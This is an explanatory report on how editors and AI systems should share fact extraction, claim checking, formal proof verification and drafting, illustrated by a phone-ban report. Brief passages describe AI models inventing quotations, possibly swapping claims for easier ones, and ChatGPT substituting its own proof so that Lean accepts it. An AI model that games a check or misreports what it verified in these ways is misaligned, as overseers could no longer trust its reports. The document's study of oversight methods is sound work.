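Invented quotations are among the easiest errors for software to find, because it can check whether the exact words appear in the source. When Fjell-Ljom's editors asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times contained quotations, although the minutes had none. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, reports that having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. A plain text search would be stricter and wouldn't depend on the model's judgement, but it raises some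 false alarms. Nguyen and Bagci's code rejected genuine quotations because the PDF had split words with hyphens at the ends of lines.

### Who should extract the facts first

Usually an AI extracts the facts for a report's fact table and a person checks them. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, reversed these roles. They collected 2,507 comparisons between scientific methods from 268 papers, and human reviewers did all the initial extraction. GPT-4 then located the evidence for each comparison in the papers and cross-checked the numbers. Where GPT-4's results differed from the human entry, a person decided. No entry could be added or changed by the model without human review.

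Manso and colleagues chose this order to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it is already there. They don't report how many errors the second pass caught, so their work shows that the method is practical on a large dataset but not that it is more accurate.

A rough calculation shows when the slower order might be worth it. Suppose a table has 100 facts, and a person takes six minutes to extract each one and three minutes to check it. Suppose also that a person and an AI would each get five of the 100 wrong.

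- If the AI extracts and a person checks every entry, the work takes 300 minutes. If seeing the AI's answer makes her catch only half of the errors, 2.5 remain.
- If a person extracts and the AI checks, the extraction takes 600 minutes. Suppose the AI flags four of the five errors and raises five false alarms. Settling those nine cases takes another 27 minutes, and one error remains.

The second order takes 327 more minutes and removes 1.5 more errors, or 218 minutes per error. With the earlier values, that extra time is worth spending on facts behind key claims, where a missed error means 600 lost minutes, but not on minor claims, where it means 20. If the person would catch 80% of the AI's errors anyway, both orders leave one error, so the AI should go first.

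The result depends on how much the AI's answer influences the checker. In the DeepMind study, raters did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. An organisation can therefore combine the two orders by having the AI find the passage and record a value, but showing the person only the passage. She enters her own value, and software compares the two. If finding the passage takes half of the six minutes, the work takes about 327 minutes and might leave only one error. It would leave more if the AI sometimes chose the wrong passage, because both values could then be wrong in the same way.

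When a person extracts the facts first, she also gets to know the studies, so she can later check the draft almost as quickly as a Bergens Tidende reporter checks a summary. She may also come across a result that no AI would have put in the table.

### Showing detail only where something disagrees

A report with 300 claims is too long for an editor to open every source, so the interface has to help her find the claims she needs to check. A staged interface starts with an overview and adds detail as she asks for it. For the phone report, the first screen could list all the claims and mark those where the checks disagreed or could not finish. Clicking on a claim would show its sentence next to the source passage, with any mismatch highlighted, and another click would open the whole study. If 45 claims were marked and each took four minutes to check, she would need three hours, instead of 20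 hours for all 300.

As with routing, the reviewer should see key claims and a random sample of the others in full, whatever the checks found, and she should give her own verdict before she sees theirs.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged interface built for food scientists who ask an AI questions about foods, chemicals and diseases. The AI answers from a large database of facts that software extracted from scientific papers. An error can arise in the database, in the choice of facts from it, or in the answer.

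Lee and colleagues first gave five people an ordinary chat window with tables of the retrieved facts beside it, and deliberately made the system err. The participants tended to fixate on the answer, trusted the tables too much, and had trouble following chains of facts. Some failures were also nearly invisible. For example, when asked why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but didn't recognise spinach as a food to search for, and the only sign of this was that the table had no row for spinach.

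VArify therefore shows users a summary of the evidence before the answer. They can then check the individual facts and the sentences in the papers that the facts came from. If the system searched for the wrong thing, they can correct the search and regenerate the answer. Six people with food science experience tried it, and some examined the evidence before revealing the answer and traced discrepancies back to their origin. A qualitative study of six people can't show whether they found more errors than they would have with the tables.

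The participants sometimes noticed gaps in the database because they knew facts that it lacked. When a fact was missing from both the retrieved evidence and the user's own knowledge, the user could not tell from the screen that it was missing. An editor who suspects such a gap has to leave the interface and search for sources, or ask someone who knows the subject better.

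## Setting the question and judging the conclusions

A grounding check can't show whether the phone report answers the right question or whether its facts justify its recommendation. The editor has to set the question before the AI starts and judge the conclusions after it finishes.

### What to settle before the run

The question "Do phone bans improve exam results?" contains three ambiguous terms. A ban may cover only lessons or the whole school day, exam results may mean the average mark or the marks of the weakest pupils, and "improve" may mean any rise or only one large enough to justify the trouble. Together these make eight possible questions, and the same studies could support a yes to some and a no to others. An AI that isn't told which question to answer will still pick one, possibly without mentioning it.

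Before the search begins, the editor therefore writes down:

- The question with its readings fixed: do bans that cover the whole school day raise the average mark in national exams?
- The evidence she will accept: studies that compare schools with a ban to similar schools without one.
- What would count as an answer. She might answer yes if at least three such studies find a rise of 2% or more and none finds a fall. She might answer no if at least three find a smaller rise or none, and no study finds a larger one. Anything else means that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

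If she waits until she has the results, she or the AI can choose the reading that gives the most interesting answer. Suppose bans do nothing and each of the eight readings has an independent 5% chance of showing a rise by luck. The chance that at least one shows a rise is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Real readings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

A researcher can't foresee every ambiguity in her plan. Eigner and colleagues' framework for checking AI-produced research, which stops for a person at four points, resolves the ones she misses with published default rules. The software applies these rules before it runs any test, so the result can't influence how the plan is interpreted. For example, their statistics tool uses a 5% significance level unless the plan gives another.

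When a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, the software tests both readings instead of applying a default. "Schools with a ban score higher" could call for a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, or a two-sided test, which looks for any difference. If the one-sided test gives p = 0.03, the two-sided test will usually give p = 0.06, so the data support the claim on only one reading. The editor then has to choose between them, and she can't do that neutrally once she knows both results, which is a good reason to fix as many readings as possible beforehand.

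### Claim, tested object and verdict

Even after the question is set, the software may test something else. Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things that are easily confused. The claim is what the author states. The tested object, which they call the artefact, is what the software runs, such as a statistical script, a simulation or a formal theorem. The verdict is the software's output, for example "p < 0.05" or "proof accepted".

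Suppose the claim is that phone bans improve exam marks. The AI writes a script that compares average mathematics marks in 40 schools with a ban and 40 without, and the statistics program returns p = 0.03. A well-tested program will calculate that result reliably, but the script covers only mathematics, while the claim is about exam marks in general. The program cannot detect this mismatch because it runs the script the AI wrote and is not given the claim.

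Eigner and colleagues count what is tested as faithful to a claim if it has the same objects and assumptions, the same conclusion down to every quantitative detail, and the same "for all" and "there exists" conditions in the same order. Everything the claim names must also exist and be well defined. In statistics, the details include the population, the test, and any correction for running many tests. The phone script is not faithful because its objects differ from those of the claim, which is about exams in general.

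Running the analysis again in a second program would not show whether the data fit the question. If Python and R give the same result to six digits, the arithmetic is right, but both analyses may cover only mathematics. Several AI systems can likewise produce the same answer while all making the same omission.

Eigner and colleagues demonstrated the problem with this claim:

The largest value of f(x) = xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37.

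The slope of this function is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is zero only at x = 1, so the function's largest value is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. The claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37, but true if the author was rounding to two places.

Before testing the claim, their system detected the ambiguity and separated the exact reading from the rounded one. The Wolfram Language, which manipulates formulas, and the proof checker Lean both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but could not prove that no other value was larger, so its result was inconclusive for both readings. A system that chose the reading easiest to confirm would have reported the claim as proved. Only the author knows which reading was meant, and an author who meant the exact value should print 1/e instead of a rounded number.

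### The four decision points

For the phone report, the framework would work like this:

1. Stating the claims and acceptance conditions. The editor writes these down before the run, together with any reading that she doesn't want to leave to a default rule. The software then freezes the list of claims, so that the AI can't quietly swap one for an easier one.
2. Reviewing the readings chosen. After the tests, the AI translates each tested object literally back into a sentence, such as "the script compares average mathematics marks in 80 schools". The editor compares this with what she meant. If it is wrong, she restates the claim and starts a new run, and the old run stays on record.
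3. Deciding open deviations. An auditor, which may be an AI, receives only the frozen claims, the source text and the final tested objects, and lists every mismatch. A mismatch is critical if the statement itself changed, and major if a number differs or a claim went unchecked. The editor can order another attempt, accept the result with a label, approve an amended claim, or stop and publish a negative verdict. If the script dropped 12 schools with incomplete records, she might accept the result as long as the report mentions it.
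4. Confirming who did what. The editor accepts or rejects the final verdicts and decides what to change in the text. She also settles doubtful entries in a record of the collaboration, which counts the times that the human changed the AI's course and the times that the AI changed the human's. The record gives no overall "AI share", because nobody can weigh one conceptual correction against thousands of lines of code.

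The auditor also changes one hypothesis, number or piece of data at a time and reruns the test. If the claim is supposed to depend on that item but the verdict stays the same, the test never used it. An editor can test a conclusion in a similar way by removing the largest study from the fact table and having the AI write the conclusion again. If the AI recommends a ban just as firmly, its recommendation probably doesn't depend on that study.

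To save time, Eigner and colleagues suggest that the person concentrate on claims with a split reading, an incomplete back-translation, conflicting tool results, a failed test or a critical mismatch. The person would then miss a claim misread the same way in every tool. Their setup makes that fairly likely, because one AI writes the formulations for all the tools, as well as the back-translations and the audit. They recommend repeating the audit on a sample with another model or a human reviewer.

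Their demonstration covered two claims and stopped before the audit. It shows that software can split an ambiguous claim, but not whether people catch errors at the later decision points or how long they need. Mathematics offers more experience with both questions.

### Computer-checked mathematics as the clearest case

As with OpenAI's October proofs, Lean leaves a person to check only that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the author intended. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal proof of a generalised version of Carleson's theorem, a 1966 result on when a sum of waves converges to the function it represents. The proof runs to about 35,600 lines, but one file of 170 lines, less than 0.5% of the total, contains the main statements and the definitions behind them. Anyone who trusts Mathlib, Lean's shared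 library of definitions and theorems, needs to read only that file, because a separate program confirms that the proof establishes exactly the statements in it.

Becker and colleagues also tested their definitions by using the general theorem to prove the classical one. The formal statement of the classical theorem is short and needs only one definition from outside Mathlib. If the general statement had been badly wrong, this proof would probably have failed. An editor can test an unfamiliar measure in the same way, by checking that it gives the expected answer in a case she already knows.

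On a larger project, it is risky to wait until the end to check the theorem statement. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes proving the wrong theorem as the most wasteful failure, because all the work after the misstatement is lost. In its system, an AI agent checks each target against the source paper before the main proving work starts.

In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians review the statements that AI agents were to prove. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, characterises the three-dimensional sphere. The agents produced about 3.2 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to check line by line, so the team divided the proof into about 90 milestones, each with a formal statement. While the agents worked, the mathematicians compared each statement with the mathematical sources,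 then checked Lean's internal version for unintended assumptions that are easy to miss. Agents could report a problem with an agreed statement but could not change it. After months of preparation, the main phase took slightly more than two weeks and cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and servers.

Writing the statement before the proof offers further protection. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 established a statement that people had written for Mathlib years earlier, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof before anyone had a complete version that a human could read.

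### How much of the statement check software can do

AI can do part of the comparison between a formal statement and the original. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested this on 471 formal statements about special mathematical functions, 289 of them incorrect. GPT-5.5, judging alone, accepted 28 of the incorrect ones. They then added a second AI check based on back-translation, a program that tries out numbers in the formula, and another that looks for empty statements. The combined checks accepted only five incorrect statements, but they flagged 45% of the correct ones, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone, so a person has more false alarms to sort out.

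One of their examples shows how subtle such an error can be. A theorem listed the points in one quarter of the plane where a certain function is zero, in order of distance from the centre. The formal version ordered them from left to right instead. No such list exists, because there are zeros arbitrarily close to the left edge and so no leftmost one. Lean can prove anything from an impossible assumption, so the proof compiled. Every AI judge accepted the statement, and only the check for empty statements caught the error.

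In another case, the formal statement was a faithful translation of a source that was wrong, and the numerical check found a counterexample. Someone then has to decide what the author should have written and whether the corrected statement is still worth proving.

Other cases have no single right answer. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers compared formal statements with the originals, and some of the differences were about whether an angle has a direction or which definition of an integral applies. Lean can sometimes prove that two versions are equivalent, but this shows only that they are true under the same conditions. Any two proved theorems are equivalent in that sense, even if one is about triangles and the other about prime numbers.

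In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. The problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is already impossible in general. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but not one that is nearly always right on ordinary papers, and it gives no reason to think that people can resolve every case either. The practical reason to involve a person is that the author, or whoever asked the question, can choose what an ambiguous sentence is supposed to mean.

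### A proved theorem with a different written proof

Authors who publish a written proof alongside Lean code also claim that the written argument works, which Lean doesn't check. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of its own.

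This happens because such systems keep revising their translation until Lean accepts it, and replacing a faulty step is often the quickest way to get it accepted.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it uses five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method. The theorem is proved either way, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound can't rely on the Lean code for it and needs a referee to check the paper.

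An editor has to know what her readers will use. If they need only the theorem, checking the formal statement is enough, but if they will build on the method, someone has to check the method.

### Judging the conclusions

The phone report has no nine-line formal statement for an expert to approve. Suppose the draft passes every automated check and recommends that ministers ban phones in all schools. The recommendation rests mainly on the 2024 study, in which only the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils gained, by 6% in mathematics. The editor still has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, how strongly to state it, and whether it matters. In the evaluation of Kosmos, the AI research system, interpretive statements like this were the least accurate.

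To test whether the evidence supports the conclusion, she can ask how the recommendation could be wrong even if every fact is right. The grounding check already showed that the ban may not have caused the rise, and a national ban would also apply to schools that don't want one. The facts support a trial in more schools better than they support a law.

For how strongly to state a result, Eigner and colleagues tie the wording to the kind of evidence:

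| Evidence | Wording allowed |
|---|---|
| A general proof, or an example that settles the claim exactly | Proved |
| Tests on particular cases | Checked on examples |
| Approximate computer arithmetic | Numerically supported |
| A statistical test with a rule fixed in advance | Supported, not supported or inconclusive |

Their statistics tool never labels a claim as proved or true. With a single non-randomised study, the editor could write at most that the evidence supports a rise in mathematics marks among the weakest pupils. If the AI has written that bans "boost results", she sends the sentence back.

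Whether the finding matters depends on things outside the sources. If the weakest quarter averages 30 marks out of 100, a 6% rise is 1.8 marks. A minister might think that gain easily justifies a ban that costs almost nothing, or might prefer to put the same political effort into tutoring. Someone who knows what the ministry can do is better placed to judge this than someone who has only read the studies.

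### Judging only after the automated checks

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving judgements of significance, novelty and taste to human reviewers, who would see the work only after automated checks. Researchers would submit a structured package of claims, code, results and failed attempts. Software would first check, within minutes, that every claim links to an experiment. An AI reviewer would then assess whether the evidence is relevant and the claims are no broader than the tests. Next, an AI agent would spend hours or days rerunning small versions of the main experiments, without seeing the reported numbers, so that it couldn't copy them. The human reviewers would also settle disputes between the researchers and the AI reviewer.

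If a person takes an hour to judge a draft's conclusions and 30% of drafts fail an automated check, running the check first saves an average of 18 minutes per draft. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) makes the same case for mathematics, where referees who no longer had to check proofs line by line could ask whether a result is significant and its proof insightful.

Liu and colleagues tested the package format, and AI agents answered 93.7% of questions correctly from the packages, compared with 72.4% from the usual paper and code. But no human reviewers took part, so this isn't evidence that people judge better when they come last. They might judge worse if a list of passed checks makes them trust the conclusion too. The editor should judge significance at the first decision point as well as the last, so that the AI doesn't spend days on an unimportant question.

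### Merali's trial

All of this assumes that a person's judgement improves the result. The best evidence against that is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a randomised trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali recruited most of them online and rejected about 90% of applicants. Of those accepted, 79% had at least three years of experience. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 models. Experts with more than five years in the field graded the work from 0 to 7.

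For tasks of analysis and writing, Merali also had the models produce answers on their own:

| Who produced the answer | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with any of the models | about 4.35 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3–3.7 |
| Best models alone | above 6 |

AI clearly helped people, but it hardly mattered which model they used. The grades of models working alone rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, while the grades of people using them stayed flat. With the weaker models, people scored 0.6 to 1 point higher than the models did alone, but with the best models they scored more than 1.6 points lower.

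Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Merali's figures imply that individual grades had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the participants were spread evenly and half of them had this kind of task, about 18 people used each model. Each group's average would then have a standard error of about 0.4, and the gap is four times that.

An editor who tries to improve an AI's conclusion may therefore make it worse, and the harm will grow as the AI gets better. The trial used models from 2025 or earlier, so the objection applies more strongly to newer ones.

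### What the trial tested

Merali concludes that participants degraded the best models' output. But participants worked with the model in a chat window rather than reviewing a finished answer, and Merali collected the models' own answers separately. Some participants may have received an excellent draft and spoiled it, while others may never have received one because they pasted in only part of the task or asked for help with a single paragraph. The average grades aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If it's the second, the remedy is to let the AI do the whole task before a person steps in, as a pipeline with decision points does.

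The pay gave people some reason to stop early. They earned $15 for a task and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, however long they took, so they earned nothing extra by raising a 5 to a 6. The pay can't be the whole explanation, since the average grade was below 5 and many people with the best models could have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

Participants were given the question, so the trial has no bearing on whether a person should choose it. Because the tasks took an average of only 26 minutes, the trial also can't show how well a person would do who had worked on the subject for weeks and knew what the client needed.

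Finally, the grades measured only quality, and an organisation may also want a person to answer for the conclusion. A person can do that without rewriting it, and readers are better off with an answer graded 6 than with one graded 4.35. As it stands, the trial is a good argument against letting an editor freely rework a stronger AI's conclusions, but it doesn't settle whether she should judge them.

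### Three ways to keep the judgement

One reply is to use better experts. In the trial, people improved drafts that were about as good as their own work but not those that were much better, so someone who would score 6 unaided might still improve a strong model's answer. However, Merali's participants were already experienced professionals, so experts would have to be chosen on more than years in the job. The trial also didn't randomly assign people of different skill.

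The mathematics projects offer some support. When an AI system failed to formalise a basic theorem about curved spaces, a mathematician reorganised the proof more clearly, and the system then finished it. In another of Mei and Douglas's tests, their checks flagged 373 of 617 formal statements from research projects. Expert reviewers confirmed 205 as defective and dismissed 149 as false alarms. In both cases, experts worked on specific problems that software had flagged or failed to solve. Neither project tested whether weaker reviewers, or none, would have done as well.

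A second reply is to limit the reviewer to accepting, rejecting or returning a conclusion, with a reason, so that she can't make a good answer worse by editing it. Suppose the AI's answers average 6 and she replaces each one she rejects with her own work, which averages 3.52. Even if she rejected answers at random, she would have to reject two-thirds of them before the average fell to 4.35. If she returns them to the AI instead, a mistaken objection may do little more than waste time.

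Several systems already work this way. The reviewer in *LeanMarathon* can't edit the statements it examines and has to file an issue for another agent to resolve. Eigner and colleagues offer nearly the same choices for mismatches. But none of their creators compared these designs with free editing. The restriction also has a drawback when the AI is weak, because it would prevent improvements like those Merali's participants made to weak models' answers. An organisation should therefore restrict editing only where the AI's own answers are better than the reviewer's.

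The third reply is to have the reviewer record her own view before she reads the AI's. For the phone report, she would read the table of key facts and write one sentence, such as "probably helps the weakest pupils in mathematics, cause unclear". The evidence for this comes from the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, where raters accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdicts, but not when they saw only its evidence. But those raters judged single sentences and did not first write down a view and then revise it. None of these studies shows that the method works for the conclusions of a whole report.

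A reviewer who has noted down a weaker answer than the AI's may defend it, and Merali's results suggest that people tend to pull strong work towards their own level. Her note should therefore stay out of the published text. If it differs from the AI's conclusion, she should send that conclusion back only if she can name the fact or assumption behind the difference. For example, she might point out that the AI mistook the 2024 study for a randomised trial. If she can't name one, she should consider that the AI may be right.

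## Deciding who writes the wording

Once the editor has accepted a conclusion, someone has to put it and the facts behind it into sentences. A person and an AI can share that job in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What the person must still read | Errors that tend to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes, AI suggests edits | Every suggested change, next to her own sentence | Her own mistakes and omissions; edits that change the meaning |
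| Person outlines, AI drafts | The whole draft, next to her notes | Invented links between facts; altered quotations; anything missing from the outline |
| AI drafts, person rewrites | The sources behind the key claims, before she starts | The AI's choice of facts and emphasis; false claims in better prose |
| AI drafts, person approves | Every claim that matters, next to its source | Errors of every kind, if she reads only the draft |

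CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the newsroom's outline-and-draft arrangement. Reporters hand their notes to a colleague, who has a version of ChatGPT turn them into a story, and then he and the reporter both check the result. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, says reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained an extra day for reporting. The AI's most common errors are in quotations, though she says none of these has reached readers.

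When the reporter checks the draft, she should look closely at words such as "because" and "despite", since notes often list facts without showing how they are connected. If an outline for the phone report has "marks rose" on one line and "homework rules tightened" on the next, the AI has to join them somehow and may invent a cause.

An editor can improve every sentence of an AI draft without opening any of its sources, even though rewriting feels more thorough than approving the draft. She also tends to keep the draft's structure, so a study the AI left out will usually still be missing.

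A person editing an AI's draft can miss mistakes. An AI drafted *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article about newspapers' AI rules, and Abu-Fadel edited it. The published text quotes someone called Fleischer without explaining who that is. Human writers make this mistake too, usually when they cut the sentence that introduced the person.

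Approving an AI draft of the phone report probably takes much less time than writing it by hand, even with two hours of proper checking. But the text looks as finished after two minutes of checking as it does after two hours.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found that articles detection software classified as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain made-up claims than those it classified as human-written. AI text was more common in small local papers, which may have fewer editors, so weaker editing could explain some of the difference.

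### How an edit changes a claim

An edit for style can change what a sentence claims. After her grounding check, the editor of the phone report had this sentence:

"In schools that chose to ban phones, the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils raised their mathematics marks 6% more over two years than in similar schools without a ban, while other pupils' marks did not change."

It is accurate but long. Suppose she asks an AI to make it shorter and more direct, and gets this:

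"Banning phones raised the mathematics marks of the weakest pupils by 6% over two years."

The new sentence is easier to read and less than half as long. The subject, the figure and the period still match the study, so a program that searches the source for "6%" and "two years" would pass it. But the edit made five changes to the claim:

1. "Rose" became "raised", so the sentence now states that the ban caused the rise.
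2. "Chose to" is gone. Readers can no longer see that these schools picked themselves and may have tightened other rules too.
3. "6% more than in similar schools" became "by 6%". If marks rose 4% in the other schools, they rose about 10% in the schools with a ban.
4. "The lowest-scoring quarter" became "the weakest pupils", which could mean a twentieth of them or half.
5. The three-quarters of pupils whose marks did not change have disappeared.

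The editor could safely have split the original into two sentences: "Over two years, mathematics marks rose 6% more among the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils in schools that chose to ban phones than in similar schools without bans. Other pupils' marks did not change." This saves only three words, because almost every word in the original was needed.

If she has already checked a sentence against its source, then after an edit she only has to check that the new version means the same as the old one. Suppose an AI copyedit rewords 90 of the claims in a 300-claim report. Comparing the old and new versions at 20 seconds each would take half an hour, while checking all 90 against their sources again at four minutes each would take six hours. This works only if the pipeline keeps the approved wording and shows her every change.

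### English Wikipedia's rule

The volunteers who write the English Wikipedia have gone further than most publishers in reserving the wording for people. From 24 November 2025 they had a guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to write new articles from scratch. They replaced it with a broader one on 20 March 2026. Complaints about AI text had been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change.

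The new rule prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest copyedits to their own writing, and may accept some after reviewing them, as long as the LLM adds no content. They may also use an LLM to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) at first allowed "refinements" to an editor's own writing. A week after the vote, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". Both versions warn that an LLM can go beyond what an editor asks and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text, as happened with the sentence about phone bans.

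Wikipedia's information page on large language models defines basic copyediting as fixing spelling, punctuation, capital letters and simple formatting, and occasionally removing redundant words or splitting a sentence that is too long. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting. Editors may still ask an LLM for an outline, a critique or a list of places where an article repeats itself. Wikipedia therefore allows the reverse of the Cleveland arrangement, with the AI suggesting an outline and a person writing the text.

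### Why Wikipedia chose a ban

The information page lists several reasons for the ban: LLMs produce made-up facts and references and conclusions that no source contains, can produce biased text that sounds neutral, and may reproduce protected text. A panel of editors and teachers, summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), emphasised whether citations support the claims. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, said that when a detector flagged student text as AI-written, he could always find some mismatch between the text and its sources. He did not report how often he finds mismatches in unflagged text that he checks as closely.

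Nguyen and Bagci's system made hardly any citation errors, so that weakness is not universal. But software had checked every step of the system's papers, while a newcomer to Wikipedia may paste in a chatbot's answer without checking it.

The other main reason is the reviewers' workload. Wikipedia relies on volunteers to check new text, and the information page describes an informal social contract under which contributors take enough care that others don't have to clean up after them. AI makes it easy to break that contract on a large scale. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an AI agent can run 24 hours a day and do far more damage than a human editor.

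The rule also changes who has to check the text. If text clearly came from an LLM, other editors can remove it without first finding a mistake, and anyone who wants to keep it has to show that it meets the site's standards. By June 2026, a later Wikipedia guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content extended this to whole editing histories, allowing editors to undo a series of contributions without reviewing them. They can do this only if the contributor has been blocked for AI use, is inactive or has agreed to the clean-up, or if editors have agreed on the removal in a public discussion. The removed edits must also fit the timing and pattern of ones that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text after checking it against its sources and taking responsibility for it.

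If someone adds 200 paragraphs and each takes ten minutes to check, volunteers would need about 33 hours to check them all. They can remove them in a fraction of that time, though readers will lose some accurate paragraphs. An organisation that pays its own editors and limits how many drafts it generates has less need for a rule that allows removal without checking.

The translation exception is harder to supervise. Wikipedia's page on LLM-assisted translation requires editors to tag raw output until someone skilled in both languages has reviewed it. But 404 Media found that AI translations were adding false statements to articles. Many came from contractors for a group called OKA, which instructed them to paste text into a chatbot and to change content only after checking that the chatbot was right. This instruction evidently did not ensure that anyone checked.

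### Newspapers that delegate summaries

Newspapers delegate more readily when the AI summarises a story that their own journalists have written. Futurism's *Who asked for this?* describes boxes of "Key Points" that the *Wall Street Journal* has placed above some articles, with a note that an AI tool wrote them from the article's text and an editor checked them. The approval arrangement is best suited to this kind of summary, because the source is a single page that the newsroom has already edited. The reporters in Norway who check AI summaries of their own stories have the same advantage. Even so, Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that Bloomberg had to redact some of its AI summaries because they got details of US tariffs wrong.

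The *New York Times* has tested a bolder version, showing a small share of visitors AI-written summaries of its stories in answer to their searches, as Tani reported in August 2026 in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*. The staff union has proposed requiring human oversight of any AI use. According to The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers*, that would make the tool impractical to run. An editor can read one summary per article, but not a new one for every search.

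### Opinion editors who refuse AI drafts

The *Times* forbids using AI to draft guest essays for its opinion pages. The *Journal* is more permissive. In August 2026 it published a piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury secretary, and Druckenmiller then confirmed that he had written it with AI. "I write everything using AI now", he said, comparing it to using a calculator. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, who said in defence that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

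Few of his colleagues agree in public. The journalism site Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 US newspapers, and Abu-Fadel reports that none of those who replied would accept AI-written pieces. *USA Today* allows only basic spelling and grammar checks. The *Los Angeles Times* allows AI for research but not for the text.

Gigot's test has some merit. Newspapers have long published pieces that communications staff wrote for politicians and executives. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, quotes the media writer Richard Tofel's view that AI-written op-eds are much like ghostwritten ones. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* told Nieman Lab that this makes it hard to justify stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their work with AI, though she would not let AI write the argument or the draft. To be consistent, an editor who refuses AI drafts because the author didn't write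 them should also refuse ghostwritten ones.

In an opinion piece, the author makes claims about the world and also claims to hold a view for the reasons given. If an AI drafted the piece, the author may have held the view for years but first encountered most of the reasons in the draft. A fact-checker can't detect this, because only the author knows which reasons they already had.

The line between editing and drafting is also hard to enforce. Albergotti ran 310 recent guest pieces from the *Times*, the *Journal* and the *Washington Post* through the detector Pangram, which labelled ten as AI-written and 40 as partly AI-written. One of the ten was by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. He said the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English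 speakers like him. The detector may have been wrong, or the refinements may have replaced more of his wording than he realised.

The *Financial Times* added a note to a column because its author had used AI to shorten it. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) asks whether it makes sense to forbid people to condense their own work this way. Shortening is risky because qualifiers are often the easiest words to cut. An author can manage that risk by comparing the two versions sentence by sentence, so a rule requiring the comparison would give most of the protection of a ban.

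### Writing as a way of thinking

The deeper objection to AI drafts is that authors find out what they think by writing. An idea can seem clear until its author has to put it into a sentence. Someone who starts to write "ministers should ban phones in all schools because" has to give a reason, and may notice that the only good study covered schools that wanted a ban. If an AI writes the sentence, the author doesn't have to come up with the reason and can miss the problem.

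Cohen (2026), in *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, tried the alternative in his wife's field, early childhood programmes. He had Claude collect 232 state laws and regulations on child care and got what looked to him like a decent review. His wife found the data mostly correct but the conclusions clumsy and too broad. She also knew ways that real child care sites differ from written policy. Writing the report by hand would not have given Cohen her decades of experience, so his trial is better evidence for the value of expertise than for the value of writing the prose by hand. It does show that a fluent draft can easily satisfy someone who doesn't know the subject.

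Cohen also quotes Carlo Cordasco, a scholar who is largely positive about AI. Cordasco suspects he has become somewhat worse at defending a complex position aloud, because he spends less time working through arguments from first principles. This is one person's impression, but such a loss would not show in the published text.

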